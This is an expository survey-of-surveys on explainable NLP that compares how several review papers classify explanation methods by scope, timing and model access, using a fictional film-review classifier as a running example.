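# How surveys of explainable NLP classify explanation methods: local versus global, post-hoc versus self-explaining

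## What do "local", "global", "post-hoc" and "self-explaining" mean?

Explainable natural language processing is the area of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain the outputs of programs that handle text, such as why a classifier marked a film review as favourable or why a question-answering system chose one answer over another. Older language systems rarely needed a separate explanation. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists rules, decision trees and logistic regression among the techniques that are inherently explainable. Neural networks gave better results but made it much harder to find out how a program arrives at an answer.

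Surveys classify the many explanation methods mainly by three properties, or axes: scope (whether an explanation covers one prediction or the whole model), timing (whether it is produced with the prediction or in a later step) and access (how much of the model's internals the method needs to see). Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers that classify such methods and found no other distinctions that the papers shared as a group.

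### A classifier and a film review

A neural text classifier first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a list of numbers called its embedding. Successive layers then recombine these lists, so that the numbers for each word also depend on neighbouring words. These intermediate lists are called hidden states. The last layer converts them into a probability for each possible label. Every stage depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A large network has many millions of them.

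*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) illustrates explanation methods with a fictional classifier of this kind and phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of labelled sentences from film reviews. The classifier gives the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive, written p(y | x; θ) = 0.91, where x is the phrase, y the label "positive" and θ the weights. It misclassifies "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", giving the correct label, "negative", a probability of only 0.18.

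### Scope and timing

A local explanation accounts for the model's output on one particular input. For the comedy phrase, it might list the words that contributed most to the 0.91. A global explanation describes how the model works in general. It might be a rule that the model classifies any review containing "best" and no negation as positive.

Local explanations do not simply add up to a global one. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the example of a saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image to which a classifier's output is most sensitive. Moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A linear model, by contrast, gives each feature the same weight in every input. In a neural classifier, a word's effect can depend on the rest of the text. "Best" presumably raises the score of the comedy phrase, but it might do nothing for "the best thing about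 this film is that it ends".

A decision tree is a flowchart of tests that ends in a label. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the path that one review takes through it is a local one. Speith observes that a very large tree may be hard to understand as a whole, although anyone can still trace an individual classification. Between local and global explanations, Madsen and colleagues also include class explanations, which summarise the model for one label only.

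A self-explaining model produces its explanation while making the prediction. Surveys also use the terms intrinsic, ante-hoc and directly interpretable. A post-hoc explanation takes an additional step, and definitions differ on when that step comes. Danilevsky and colleagues place it after the model has made its prediction, while Madsen and colleagues require only that training has finished. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it does for methods that involve no prediction. For example, a map of the classifier's embeddings, which might show "best" close to "finest", requires a trained model but no review to classify. Madsen and colleagues count such maps as post-hoc.

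"Self-explaining" also covers more than one kind of model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey that extends to large language models, separates models that are interpretable by nature from models deliberately designed to be interpretable. Its example of the second kind is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts the label from a layer of concepts with human names (for a film review, perhaps "funny" or "original").

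Crossing scope with timing gives four combinations:

| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Attention weights that the classifier computes while it scores the comedy phrase | LIME, run on the comedy phrase once the classifier has scored it |
| Global | A decision tree that does the classifying itself | A decision tree that imitates a neural classifier across many reviews |

Both post-hoc entries imitate the classifier with a second model. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input, for example by leaving out words at random. It runs the classifier on each copy, records the probabilities, and fits a small linear model to the results. The weights of that model are the explanation. A large positive weight on "best" would mean that copies containing "best" tended to score higher. The linear model is meant to hold only for inputs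 close to this one phrase.

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) traces the global version of the idea to Trepan, an algorithm that Craven and colleagues published in 1996. Trepan queries a neural network and builds a single decision tree from its outputs. Ordinary tree-building has few training examples left in each branch near the bottom of the tree, but Trepan can have the network label as many new examples as it needs for each split. In both LIME and Trepan, the imitation may reach the same outputs as the original model by completely different mechanisms, a weakness that Danilevsky and colleagues point out.

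### Model access

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, which makes it a black-box method. Other methods need more, and Madsen and colleagues arrange them along a rough scale. The scale starts with methods that only run the model, followed by those that also use its training data, those that compute gradients (the rates at which the output changes as the input changes), and those that use the embeddings. White-box methods, which have access to every weight and operation, come next, and methods that work only with one architecture are last. Someone who can reach a model only through a company's interface, and cannot see its weights, is limited to the black-box end.

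Many surveys express this axis as a choice between model-agnostic methods, which apply to any model, and model-specific ones. How widely a method applies is separate from what access it needs, although Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* links the two by defining model-agnostic tools as unable to access a model's weights or structure. Computing a gradient for the comedy phrase requires access to the inside of the network, yet the procedure works on nearly every neural network in use. Conversely, Trepan's inventors presented it as a way to explain neural networks, but Guidotti and colleagues observe that it could explain any other black box equally well because it only queries the network.

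Opinions differ on whether access is a separate third axis. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a survey of explanation methods for software that analyses tissue images, describes the three axes as independent, but notes that most methods in its field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), access usually coincides with timing, because intrinsic models are model-specific and post-hoc methods are usually model-agnostic. Speith applies the agnostic/specific distinction only to post-hoc methods. Søgaard, who compared ten existing taxonomies, argues that every dimension added to scope and timing brings inconsistency or redundancy.

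The doubters seem right about self-explaining models. A decision tree is its own explanation, so it makes little sense to ask which other models the explanation method would suit. The question does matter for post-hoc methods, because LIME can be applied to any classifier, while gradients require a differentiable model. Classifying methods by when they produce an explanation misses this difference.

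### What the main families of method produce

Applied to the comedy phrase, the methods that the surveys discuss would produce very different things.

- Gradient methods measure how quickly the 0.91 would change if the embedding of "best", or of any other word, shifted slightly.
- A surrogate model, such as LIME's linear model, is a simpler stand-in whose own workings show how much "best" or "unpredictable" adds to the score.
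- Attention is a component of many networks that assigns each word a weight when the network mixes their hidden states, so that "best" might turn out to carry far more weight than "and".
- An extracted rationale is a part of the input, perhaps "best and most unpredictable", that the system puts forward as the evidence for its label.
- A free-text explanation is an ordinary sentence, such as "the reviewer ranks this comedy above every other film of the year", that the classifier or a companion model generates.
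- A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states, for instance to test whether the state at "unpredictable" encodes the fact that the word is an adjective.
- Training-data attribution looks for the training examples that did most to bring about the 0.91, which might include an earlier rave about some other comedy.

Gradients, LIME and attention all end in a score for each word, and the general name for this is feature attribution.

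Two further terms concern the quality of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. A copy of all the classifier's weights is as faithful as an explanation can be, but it is useless to almost any reader. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. A critic's own reasons for liking the comedy would be highly plausible, even if the classifier had based its output of 0.91 on the number of commas.

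Lipton describes a system in which Krening and colleagues trained one model to play a game and a second model to put the first one's strategy into words. Because the second model learned from human players' explanations, Lipton notes, its sentences may sound right without faithfully describing the first model's decisions.

A method's place on the three axes does not answer either question. A self-explaining model is not necessarily faithful, even though nothing comes between the prediction and the explanation. Madsen and colleagues quote Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified".

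### Where the axes came from

Both distinctions predate the surveys of explainable NLP. They took shape between 2016 and 2018 in general work on explainable AI, when the European Union's data protection regulation, with its much-debated "right to explanation", was about to take effect.

Lipton's paper gave an early version of the timing axis. It divided the field into transparency ("how does the model work?") and post-hoc explanation ("what else can the model tell me?"). Lipton described three levels of transparency: a person can step through the entire model in reasonable time, make sense of each of its parts, or understand how the training algorithm behaves. No type of model is inherently transparent at the first level, since a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He classed local explanations as one type of post-hoc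 explanation, alongside text, visualisation and explanation by example, rather than treating scope as a separate axis. He also cautioned that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation was not absolute.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe scope in terms of what the user needs. A scientist who wants to know which features govern galaxy formation needs a global explanation, while someone whose loan application a bank has rejected needs a local one. They hypothesized that tasks with the same scope call for similar explanations, and they wanted experiments with people to test this. Later surveys mostly treat scope as a fixed property of a method, which is a less cautious use of the same terms.

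Guidotti and colleagues gave the most formal treatment. They write b for the black box and c for a comprehensible model, and distinguish four problems. Model explanation means finding a c that imitates b on all inputs and that people can read as a whole. Outcome explanation means giving only the reasons for b's output on one record. Inspection means producing a picture of some aspect of b's behaviour, such as how its predictions respond when one input varies. In transparent design there is no b, and the researcher trains a comprehensible c directly on the data. The first two problems differ in scope, and transparent design differs from the other three in timing.

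They also distinguish a comprehensible model's accuracy, which is its agreement with the true labels, from its fidelity, which is its agreement with the black box. A surrogate for the film-review classifier gains fidelity but loses accuracy when it copies the classifier's mistake on "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". Fidelity in this sense compares only outputs, so it is weaker than faithfulness, which concerns the process that produces them.

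Many later writers took their definitions from *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, a broad overview by Adadi and Berrada (2018). Schwalbe and Finzel (2023) still credit them for the meaning of "local" and "global" in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than fifty surveys. Danilevsky and colleagues cite them, together with Guidotti and colleagues, as the source of the scope and timing axes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes Adadi and Berrada's groupings as rough, neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.

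Little of this work dealt with language. Lipton's examples include pneumonia patients, credit scores and image classifiers. Guidotti and colleagues' summary table lists 54 methods, of which 40 take only tabular data, 6 only images and 2 only text. The other 6 accept any kind of data. A column in a table, such as a patient's blood pressure, means the same thing in every row, so a decision tree or rule can refer to it directly. Text has to be converted to vectors before a model can process it, and Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that trees and rules then no longer apply without some transformation or approximation.

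Their scheme also assumes that the explainer is separate from the black box it explains. Danilevsky and colleagues found that this assumption fits surrogate models well but fits most recent NLP work less well, because there the same neural network can both make the prediction and supply the explanation.

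## How did the surveys of 2020 to 2022 sort explanation methods?

Between 2020 and 2022, five groups of researchers surveyed the methods for explaining neural language models. All five have a post-hoc class, and each has a different name for its opposite: self-explaining, in-built, joint, intrinsic, or inherently interpretable. They have less in common on the other axes. Only two of the five sort methods by scope, and only two by model access. They also chose their papers by very different rules, and some of their apparent findings about the field follow from those rules. (Lyu and colleagues wrote another survey in the same period, which they organised around faithfulness.)

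### Fifty papers in four boxes

Danilevsky and colleagues presented their survey in December 2020 and believed it was the first on explainable AI for language. They had in mind an end user who wants to know how a model arrived at a particular result. Guidotti and colleagues had called this the outcome explanation problem.

Danilevsky and colleagues searched the titles of papers from four major conferences (ACL, NAACL, EMNLP and COLING) between 2013 and 2019 for words such as "explainability", "interpretability" or "transparent". They expected to miss some relevant work, but argued that researchers who see explainability as a major part of a paper will probably mention it in the title. Of the 107 papers they found, they discarded 57 that did not focus on how a model arrives at its result, which left 50. At least two reviewers read each one and consulted others when they disagreed. They put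 papers that fitted several categories into the one that suited them best.

| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 35 | 11 | 46 |
| Global | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 50 |

The four global papers have little in common. Pryzant and colleagues wrote two of them, one of which relates the performance of advertisements to their writing style. Liu and colleagues built a taxonomy to interpret a network's embeddings. Pröllochs and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find simple rules for negation, and their paper is the only self-explaining one of the four.

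Danilevsky and colleagues considered the two axes convenient but too coarse, so they added three layers. The technique is the general approach to deriving an explanation, the operation is the computation that makes it possible, and the visualisation is what the user sees. They separated derivation from display because engineers produce the raw scores, while designers should ideally decide how to show them. For the comedy phrase, the technique might be feature importance, the operation attention, and the visualisation a heat map with "best" in the darkest shade.

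They found five techniques:

- Feature importance (29 papers) is their term for feature attribution, applied to words or to other features.
- Surrogate models (8 papers) include methods such as LIME.
- Declarative induction (7 papers) produces rules, trees or short programs that a person can read.
- Example-driven methods (3 papers) present similar cases, usually from the labelled data.
- Provenance (3 papers) shows some or all of the steps that led to the answer, which suits question answering over a database of facts.

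The operations include computing gradients, using attention, perturbing the input, and designing a network whose components people can recognise. Papers that use the same operation can fall into different categories. For instance, the survey's table lists gradient saliency under both local post-hoc and local self-explaining methods.

Of the 35 papers in the largest category, local self-explaining, 22 use feature importance. Many networks of the time already had an attention layer, and displaying its weights as a heat map was an easy way to offer an explanation, though Danilevsky and colleagues wrote that it was still unsettled how much attention explains. Some of the 35 papers do present models that researchers built to be understood, as the category's name might suggest, such as those that generate a readable program to solve a mathematical problem.

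Few of the papers had tested their explanations rigorously. Thirty-two of the 50 had no evaluation or only an informal one, typically a discussion of whether a few examples matched human intuition. Twelve compared the explanations with some ground truth, and nine asked people to judge them (a few did both). The human evaluations involved between 1 and 25 people. The counts therefore show how researchers designed their methods, but most of the papers gave little evidence that the explanations were good.

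Danilevsky and colleagues also noted that an explanation may cover only part of the process that leads from input to output. They compared two systems for mathematical word problems. Amini and colleagues' system shows the sequence of operations that leads to the answer, but not how it got those operations from the wording of the problem. Ling and colleagues' system adds text that describes the reasoning behind each formula, so it explains more of the process. Both systems explain a single answer, and the local-global and post-hoc/self-explaining distinctions don't capture how they differ.

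### Local explanations for non-specialists

Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) cover only local methods in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*. They left out global methods because understanding the whole logic of a model often requires a special type of model or major changes to an existing one, whereas local methods tend to work with the models that people already use. The survey therefore does not use the distinction between local and global to sort the methods it covers.

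They divided local methods into three groups by the kind of explanation:

- Feature importance covers extracted rationales, perturbation of the input, attention weights, and attribution methods such as gradients.
- Natural language explanation covers free text that a model generates.
- Probing covers tests of what a model's hidden states and embeddings encode.

They omitted most work on explanation by example and on counterfactuals (altered inputs that show what would have changed the prediction) because they thought language researchers had only begun to study these topics. They also excluded sentences that a system makes by filling in a template. Danilevsky and colleagues had included such systems, among them one that answers questions from a knowledge base and explains its answers this way.

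The distinction by timing applies across the three groups. A post-hoc method works on a finished model, while an "in-built" interpretation is closely integrated into the model. Luo and colleagues counted an interpretation as in-built if the model's workings are easy to understand, as in a decision tree, or if the model generates the interpretation "in an opaque manner", as when it writes a text explanation while making its prediction.

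Luo and colleagues' "in-built" class is much broader than Lipton's "transparency", from which the timing axis partly derives. Suppose the film-review classifier outputs "positive" together with the sentence "the reviewer ranks this comedy above every other film of the year". Lipton treated explanations in text as post-hoc. Luo and colleagues class this one as in-built, although the process that wrote the sentence is as hard to inspect as the process that chose the label. To their credit, they acknowledge this in their definition. A reader can tell from the word "in-built" where an explanation came from, but still has to find out whether it is faithful.

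Luo and colleagues handled that issue separately, proposing four qualities for judging an explanation: faithfulness, stability (similar inputs should get similar explanations), comprehensibility and trustworthiness. They discussed the groups in these terms but did not score them. They considered rationales easy to read because researchers train the systems to select short runs of consecutive words. Gradient-based attribution is more useful to experts who want to diagnose a model. Anyone can read a free-text explanation, but it has no formal guarantee of faithfulness. They suggested that the worst case might be an unfaithful explanation that people trust.

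Probing fits awkwardly in this survey. Luo and colleagues wrote for users with no expertise in machine learning, yet they conceded that probes serve researchers who want to understand a model better. A probe also learns from the hidden states of many sentences, so it does not obviously explain any single prediction.

### Training data or test input

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods by where they find the cause of a prediction, rather than by scope. Test-focused methods find it in the input. For the comedy phrase, they might pick out "best". Training-focused methods identify the training examples responsible, such as a rave review of another comedy.

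Hybrid methods combine the two. Sun and colleagues describe a procedure that first finds the most important word by measuring how strongly the score for the predicted label responds to small changes in each word's embedding. It then estimates how much each training example contributed to that sensitivity. In one of their examples, the input is "i loved it !" and the most important word is "loved". For one of the two models tested, the training example that contributed most to the sensitivity to "loved" was "i loved this film".

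Sun and colleagues' other axis separates "joint" from post-hoc methods. In a joint method, the component that provides the explanation is part of the main model and trains along with it. In a post-hoc method, researchers develop that component after the main model has finished training. Sun and colleagues thus classify methods by when the explaining component is trained relative to the main model, whereas Danilevsky and colleagues had classified them by when the explanation appears relative to the prediction.

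Crossing the two axes gives the following picture:

| | Joint | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Training-focused | Some kernel-based methods, which compare the input with selected training examples | Influence functions, nearest neighbours, other kernel-based methods |
| Test-focused | Attention, explanation generation | Saliency maps |
| Hybrid | None | Influence functions combined with saliency |

Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less. Nearest-neighbour methods retrieve the training examples whose hidden states are closest to those of the input.

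Sun and colleagues applied these labels to whole families, which hides some differences between methods. "Explanation generation" covers extracted rationales, free text, concept-based explanations, and hierarchical explanations, which split a sentence into smaller and smaller phrases and score each one. They acknowledged that some of these methods are post-hoc, but called the family joint because most of the work in it trains the explainer and the main model together. One of the hierarchical methods works on any neural model, so it doesn't require joint training, but it is still labeled joint.

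The scheme also has no natural place for studies of a model as a whole. Sun and colleagues mentioned probing and the interpretation of word embeddings only in a short section called "Miscellaneous". They used "global perspective" to describe how hybrid methods cover both the training data and the input, but these methods still explain a single prediction.

### Model access as a scale

Madsen and colleagues posted their survey in 2021 and published it in 2022. They covered only post-hoc methods in depth, mainly because of accountability. If a deployed model causes harm, someone may have to explain the model afterward, whether or not its designers planned for that. Post-hoc methods also don't affect the model's performance, and companies rarely build intrinsically interpretable models because each task tends to need its own design.

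Their main table is a grid. The rows are ten forms of communication, in rough order of abstraction:

- Five are local: important input words, adversarial examples (altered inputs that make the model fail), influential training examples, counterfactuals, and natural language.
- One explains a class: concepts.
- Four are global: the model's vocabulary, ensembles of representative examples, linguistic information, and rules.

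Madsen and colleagues ordered the rows by how abstract the explanations are, because people want an explanation to select one or two causes from many. A more abstract explanation is usually easier to understand but may reflect the model less accurately. They warned that the order is approximate. For example, a printout of every weight would be a global explanation but also the least abstract one possible.

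The columns rank methods by how much access to the model they need, in six steps from only running the model to depending on one architecture. This scale makes finer distinctions than the choice between model-agnostic and model-specific, as four ways of scoring the words in the comedy phrase show. SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by running the model on many combinations of words, is at the black-box end. LIME is one step up because Madsen and colleagues list the dataset as a requirement, although a version that only leaves words out of the phrase would seem not to need it. Gradients are on the next step. Attention is at the far end, in a column for intrinsic methods that depend on the architecture.

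A two-way axis handles gradient-based methods badly, because they need access to a model's internals but work on nearly any neural network. Madsen and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting methods by how much information they need, with gradients and embeddings as two of the levels. They did not count needing either one as a restriction on which models a method can explain, since neural language models usually have both. Only the methods in the last column of their table are restricted to certain architectures. Someone with limited access to a model can read the table from the left and stop at the first column that requires something they do not have.

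Madsen and colleagues acknowledged that some requirements do not fit the scale's order. They used extra symbols to mark these, such as a second model, an additional dataset, or copies of the model saved during training. Polyjuice, a method for generating counterfactuals, is in the black-box column, which means that it needs little access to the model under study. It may still be a lot of work to set up, because it needs both a second model and an additional dataset.

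The other addition is the class explanation, which Madsen and colleagues illustrated with a study of gender bias by Vig and colleagues, who used a small version of the language model GPT-2. It works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The nurse said that", and divide the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation ("he") by that of the stereotypical one ("she").
2. Replace "nurse" with "man" and record the values that one attention head, a small component of the network, computes.
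3. Run the original prompt again, but force that head to use the recorded values.
4. Measure how much the ratio changes, and average the result over many prompts.

If the ratio changes a lot, that head accounts for much of the bias. The result is more general than an explanation of one prompt, but it concerns only a few output words, so Madsen and colleagues gave it its own category. They argued that something between local and global explanations would be useful, because local ones offer only anecdotal evidence and global ones can be too abstract. That seems reasonable, but the case for a third scope was weak because this was the only method they placed there.

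The grid also doesn't show how common each type of explanation is. Madsen and colleagues chose diverse methods and tried to fill as much of the grid as they could. They left out much of the large literature on input features and linguistic information so that it would not crowd out the rest.

### From word embeddings to decisions

In *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models*, El Zini and Awad (2022) sorted explanation methods along three axes, which they called the how, the what and the which. The "how" axis separates models that are interpretable by design from post-hoc explanations. The "what" axis is the part of the system being explained, which can be the word embeddings at the input, the hidden representations during processing, or the decisions at the output. The "which" axis separates model-agnostic methods from model-specific ones.

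Work at the input level often doesn't concern a particular prediction. In an ordinary embedding, each word has a value on several hundred dimensions, and no single dimension has an obvious meaning. Some researchers therefore build sparse embeddings, in which most values are zero and each dimension applies to a smaller set of related words. To test them, they take the four words that rank highest on one dimension, add an unrelated "intruder", and ask people to find it, which is easy if the dimension has a clear meaning. El Zini and Awad report that people identified the intruder with a precision of about 92% for one sparse embedding, about 75% for two others, and 42% for a fourth. The test measures how readable an embedding is, but not how a classifier uses it.

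At the processing level, researchers study what a network's layers represent. Blevins and colleagues, for example, trained classifiers on the hidden states of recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. They found that deeper layers captured higher-level syntactic features. The output level includes the methods that Danilevsky and colleagues had focused on, such as LIME and extracted rationales.

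The "which" axis does little to distinguish methods in most of this survey. El Zini and Awad describe all the methods for embeddings, recurrent networks and transformers (the architecture behind current language models) as model-specific. They find both model-specific and model-agnostic methods only at the output level. This is because a method that examines hidden states needs access to them. The three axes are therefore not independent, since a reader who knows that a method explains the inside of a model also knows that it is model-specific.

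### Four global papers, or more than fifty?

According to El Zini and Awad, Danilevsky and colleagues had claimed that the literature contained only four papers on global explanations. El Zini and Awad criticised this count and devoted three sections to over 50 papers on word embeddings, recurrent networks and transformers that they said the earlier survey had missed. They accepted that these papers are hard to find because many lack the usual keywords.

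Danilevsky and colleagues had already given a simpler reason for the low number, which they called "not surprising". Their survey covered explanations that justify predictions and excluded explanations of a model's behaviour in general. That removed most of the work that could have belonged in the category, leaving four papers.

Their conclusion was less careful, however, which makes the misunderstanding easier to forgive. In it, they wrote that the number might seem surprising and offered another explanation, that rules and decision trees are so clearly explainable that researchers rarely advertise them as explainable, and the field concentrates on black boxes instead. This may be true, but the count is poor evidence for it, because they discarded 57 papers as off topic before counting and did not report how many of those dealt with models in general.

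*Analogies Explained*, by Allen and Hospedales, is one of the papers that El Zini and Awad added. It gives a mathematical account of why word embeddings support analogies such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" giving "queen". Its title contains a suitable keyword, but the search did not cover ICML, the general machine learning conference where it appeared. Even if the search had found it, the paper would probably have failed the relevance test, because it does not explain how a model reaches a prediction.

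The two surveys also seem to have meant different things by "global". For Danilevsky and colleagues, a global explanation reveals how the model's predictive process works, independently of any particular input. Many of the additional papers describe something general about a model without explaining how it makes predictions. For example, a study may show that a layer encodes parts of speech without showing whether the model uses them. El Zini and Awad were right that the earlier survey omitted a large body of research, but that doesn't mean there were more than 50 global explanations in the earlier survey's sense.

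The surveys differ even more in how much of the work they class as self-explaining rather than post-hoc. Danilevsky and colleagues classed 36 of their 50 papers (72%) as self-explaining. El Zini and Awad concluded that most of the work they surveyed was post-hoc and that researchers had neglected inherently interpretable models because changing and retraining a large network is expensive. They knew of only two works that used inherently interpretable models to explain individual decisions, one by Lei and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues, whereas Danilevsky and colleagues had counted 35 local self-explaining papers.

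The surveys by Danilevsky and colleagues and by El Zini and Awad give opposite views of the field. This is partly because Danilevsky and colleagues treated attention as self-explaining, while El Zini and Awad discussed it mainly at the processing level. The search rules also contributed. Danilevsky and colleagues do not cite *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, in which Lei and colleagues presented a well-known early system for extracting rationales, perhaps because the title did not match their keywords.

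In a later survey, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) used a much broader rule. They counted any approach that gives insight into a mechanism of a language system, and expressly included the analysis of models. They retrieved over 14,000 papers and used a language model to select about 2,000 relevant ones and label them. Its labels agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time.

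Calderon and Reichart kept scope, timing and access as axes and sorted the methods into seven families. Three are global: probing, mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal components), and diagnostic sets (collections of test cases for particular abilities or biases). Feature attribution and natural language explanation are local, and the other two families can be either. These counts don't show how many papers study each family, but global explanation is clearly no longer a marginal category.

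They justified the broad rule on the grounds that users have different needs. A regulator may only want to know whether a model performs equally well for two groups of people, which does not require explaining any single decision. The end user Danilevsky and colleagues had in mind wants to know about one result. Both are sensible starting points for a survey, but they lead to different collections of papers, so a figure such as "46 of 50 are local" applies only to the collection it came from.

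### The five surveys compared

| Survey | Name for the opposite of post-hoc | Scope | Model access | Other axes | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | Self-explaining | Local, global | Not an axis | Technique, operation, visualisation | Studies of a model's general behaviour; papers without a keyword in the title |
| Luo and colleagues | In-built | Local only | Not an axis | Kind of explanation: feature importance, natural language, probing | Global methods, most counterfactuals, explanation by example, template sentences |
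| Sun and colleagues | Joint | Not an axis | Not an axis | Training-focused, test-focused, hybrid | Probing and the interpretation of embeddings, apart from a brief mention |
| Madsen and colleagues | Intrinsic | Local, class, global | Six steps, from running the model to depending on its architecture | Form of communication, by level of abstraction | Intrinsic methods, apart from a few examples; much of the work on input features and linguistic information |
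| El Zini and Awad | By design, or inherently interpretable | Not an axis | Model-agnostic, model-specific | Input, processing or output level | General explanation methods that nobody had validated on language tasks |

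## Do the surveys put the same method in the same place?

Four surveys variously classify attention weights as self-explaining, intrinsic, joint or post-hoc. The first three terms mean roughly the same thing, but "post-hoc" means the opposite. The surveys also disagree about whether probes explain one prediction or the whole model, and about how to classify several other well-known methods.

The table below compares where six works place five methods. Four of the works are surveys from 2020 to 2022. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) sorts methods into five families and then describes each by its timing, scope and model access. *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2022) leaves out the timing axis and separates "forward" from "backward" methods. CAGE is a language model that Rajani and colleagues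 trained to write explanations for answers to commonsense questions. Blank cells are not part of the comparison.

| Method | Danilevsky and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Madsen and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues | Søgaard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Local, self-explaining | Local, in-built | Test-focused, joint | Local, intrinsic | Local or global, post-hoc | Local, forward |
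| Gradients | Local, both self-explaining and post-hoc | Local | Test-focused, post-hoc | Local, post-hoc | Local, post-hoc | Local, backward |
| Probes | Outside the survey's scope | Local | "Miscellaneous" | Global, post-hoc | Outside the survey's scope | Global, forward |
| CAGE | Local, self-explaining | | Test-focused, joint | Local, post-hoc | | |
| Influence functions | | Left out | Training-focused, post-hoc | Local, post-hoc | | Local, forward |

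### Why the placements differ

The two surveys classify attention differently because they disagree about what counts as the explanation. Danilevsky and colleagues call a method self-explaining if it uses information that the model produces while predicting. Attention weights fit that description because the network computes them as it makes a prediction, and here the weights themselves are the explanation. Lyu and colleagues group attention with research on individual neurons, under the analysis of model-internal structures. They class the whole family as post-hoc, meaning that an external method explains the model after it has made its prediction. On this view, the explanation is what a researcher later does with the weights.

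Danilevsky and colleagues' table puts gradient saliency in both of its local categories, post-hoc and self-explaining. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of a post-hoc method as one that needs an additional operation after the prediction. Computing a gradient seems to be such an operation, because the network has to produce an output first. One reason for the double listing is that they sorted papers rather than operations. For instance, they cite Aubakirova and Bansal's study of how a network recognises politeness both as an example of gradient saliency and as a representative self-explaining paper.

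Danilevsky and colleagues classify two closely related papers by Croce and colleagues differently, the 2018 paper as post-hoc and the 2019 paper as self-explaining. Both papers explain a prediction by pointing to similar examples, which they choose with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes relevance scores back through the network one layer at a time. Sun and colleagues give this family of kernel-based methods both labels.

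The conflict over CAGE has a simpler cause. Rajani and colleagues used it in two ways. In one, which Sun and colleagues describe and call joint, the language model generates text before any answer is predicted, and a second model uses that text to help predict the answer. In the other, which Madsen and colleagues describe and call post-hoc, the language model already has the answer and generates a justification for it. Both labels are reasonable, but the CAGE paper covers both versions, so it has no single place on the timing axis. Danilevsky and colleagues list it as self-explaining without distinguishing the versions.

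The surveys disagree about whether probes are local or global. Luo and colleagues include them among local methods because they examine a model's internal states for particular inputs. Madsen and colleagues call them global because the results summarise the model. Lyu and colleagues leave them out because a probe helps establish what a model knows, whereas their survey is about why a model makes a prediction.

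Madsen and colleagues call influence functions local because they explain one prediction. They also classify two related methods, TracIn and representer point selection, as local. Søgaard agrees about influence functions but lists the other two as global. Rajagopal and colleagues, who introduced the text classifier SelfExplain in 2021, described retrieving influential training examples as a form of global interpretation. They seem to have meant that the explanation draws on the whole training set, even though it may concern a single prediction.

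### Ten taxonomies and their faults

Søgaard thinks that such conflicts arise because the categories themselves are faulty. He made the case in a book, *Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021), and then more briefly in the 2022 paper. He examined ten taxonomies, including those of Guidotti and colleagues, Adadi and Berrada, Molnar, and Danilevsky and colleagues. He concluded that every one of them had at least one of three faults:

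- A taxonomy is redundant if one of its distinctions follows from another. In Molnar's, for example, every model-agnostic method is also post-hoc, because a self-explaining method has to suit the architecture of its model.
- A taxonomy is incomplete if some methods fit nowhere.
- A taxonomy is inconsistent if its categories rest on different criteria, so that a method can belong to several at once.

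A taxonomy by Kotonya and Toni has the last two faults. They divide explanations into those based on attention, those that discover rules, and those that summarise. The first category is defined by a part of the model, and the other two by the form of the explanation. A method that derives rules from attention weights therefore belongs in two categories. The taxonomy also has no category for a method that reads the gates of a recurrent network (the components that control what the network remembers).

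Only six methods appeared in more than one of the ten taxonomies, and the taxonomies classified four of them differently: LIME, influence functions, layer-wise relevance propagation, and TCAV. TCAV learns to recognise a concept, such as stripes in a photograph, from a model's hidden states and then measures how much the concept matters to a prediction. Most taxonomies classify LIME as local, but Das and colleagues classify it as both local and global. Six methods is a small sample, although the table above shows similar disagreement among surveys of language processing.

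Some of Søgaard's criticisms are mistaken. Danilevsky and colleagues classify 27 of the 29 feature-importance papers they survey as local and 22 as self-explaining, but Søgaard writes that they consider most attribution methods global and post-hoc. He also challenges Molnar's taxonomy by asking for a post-hoc method whose explanation is an interpretable model. LIME is such a method, since it produces a linear model after the prediction.

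Søgaard's main argument is that "post-hoc" means different things for local and global methods. For a local method, researchers use it to mean after inference, when the model produces an output. For a global method, they use it to mean after training. A saliency map for the comedy phrase can be computed only after the model outputs 0.91, whereas a probe needs only a trained model. Søgaard concludes that any taxonomy that crosses scope with timing is therefore inconsistent.

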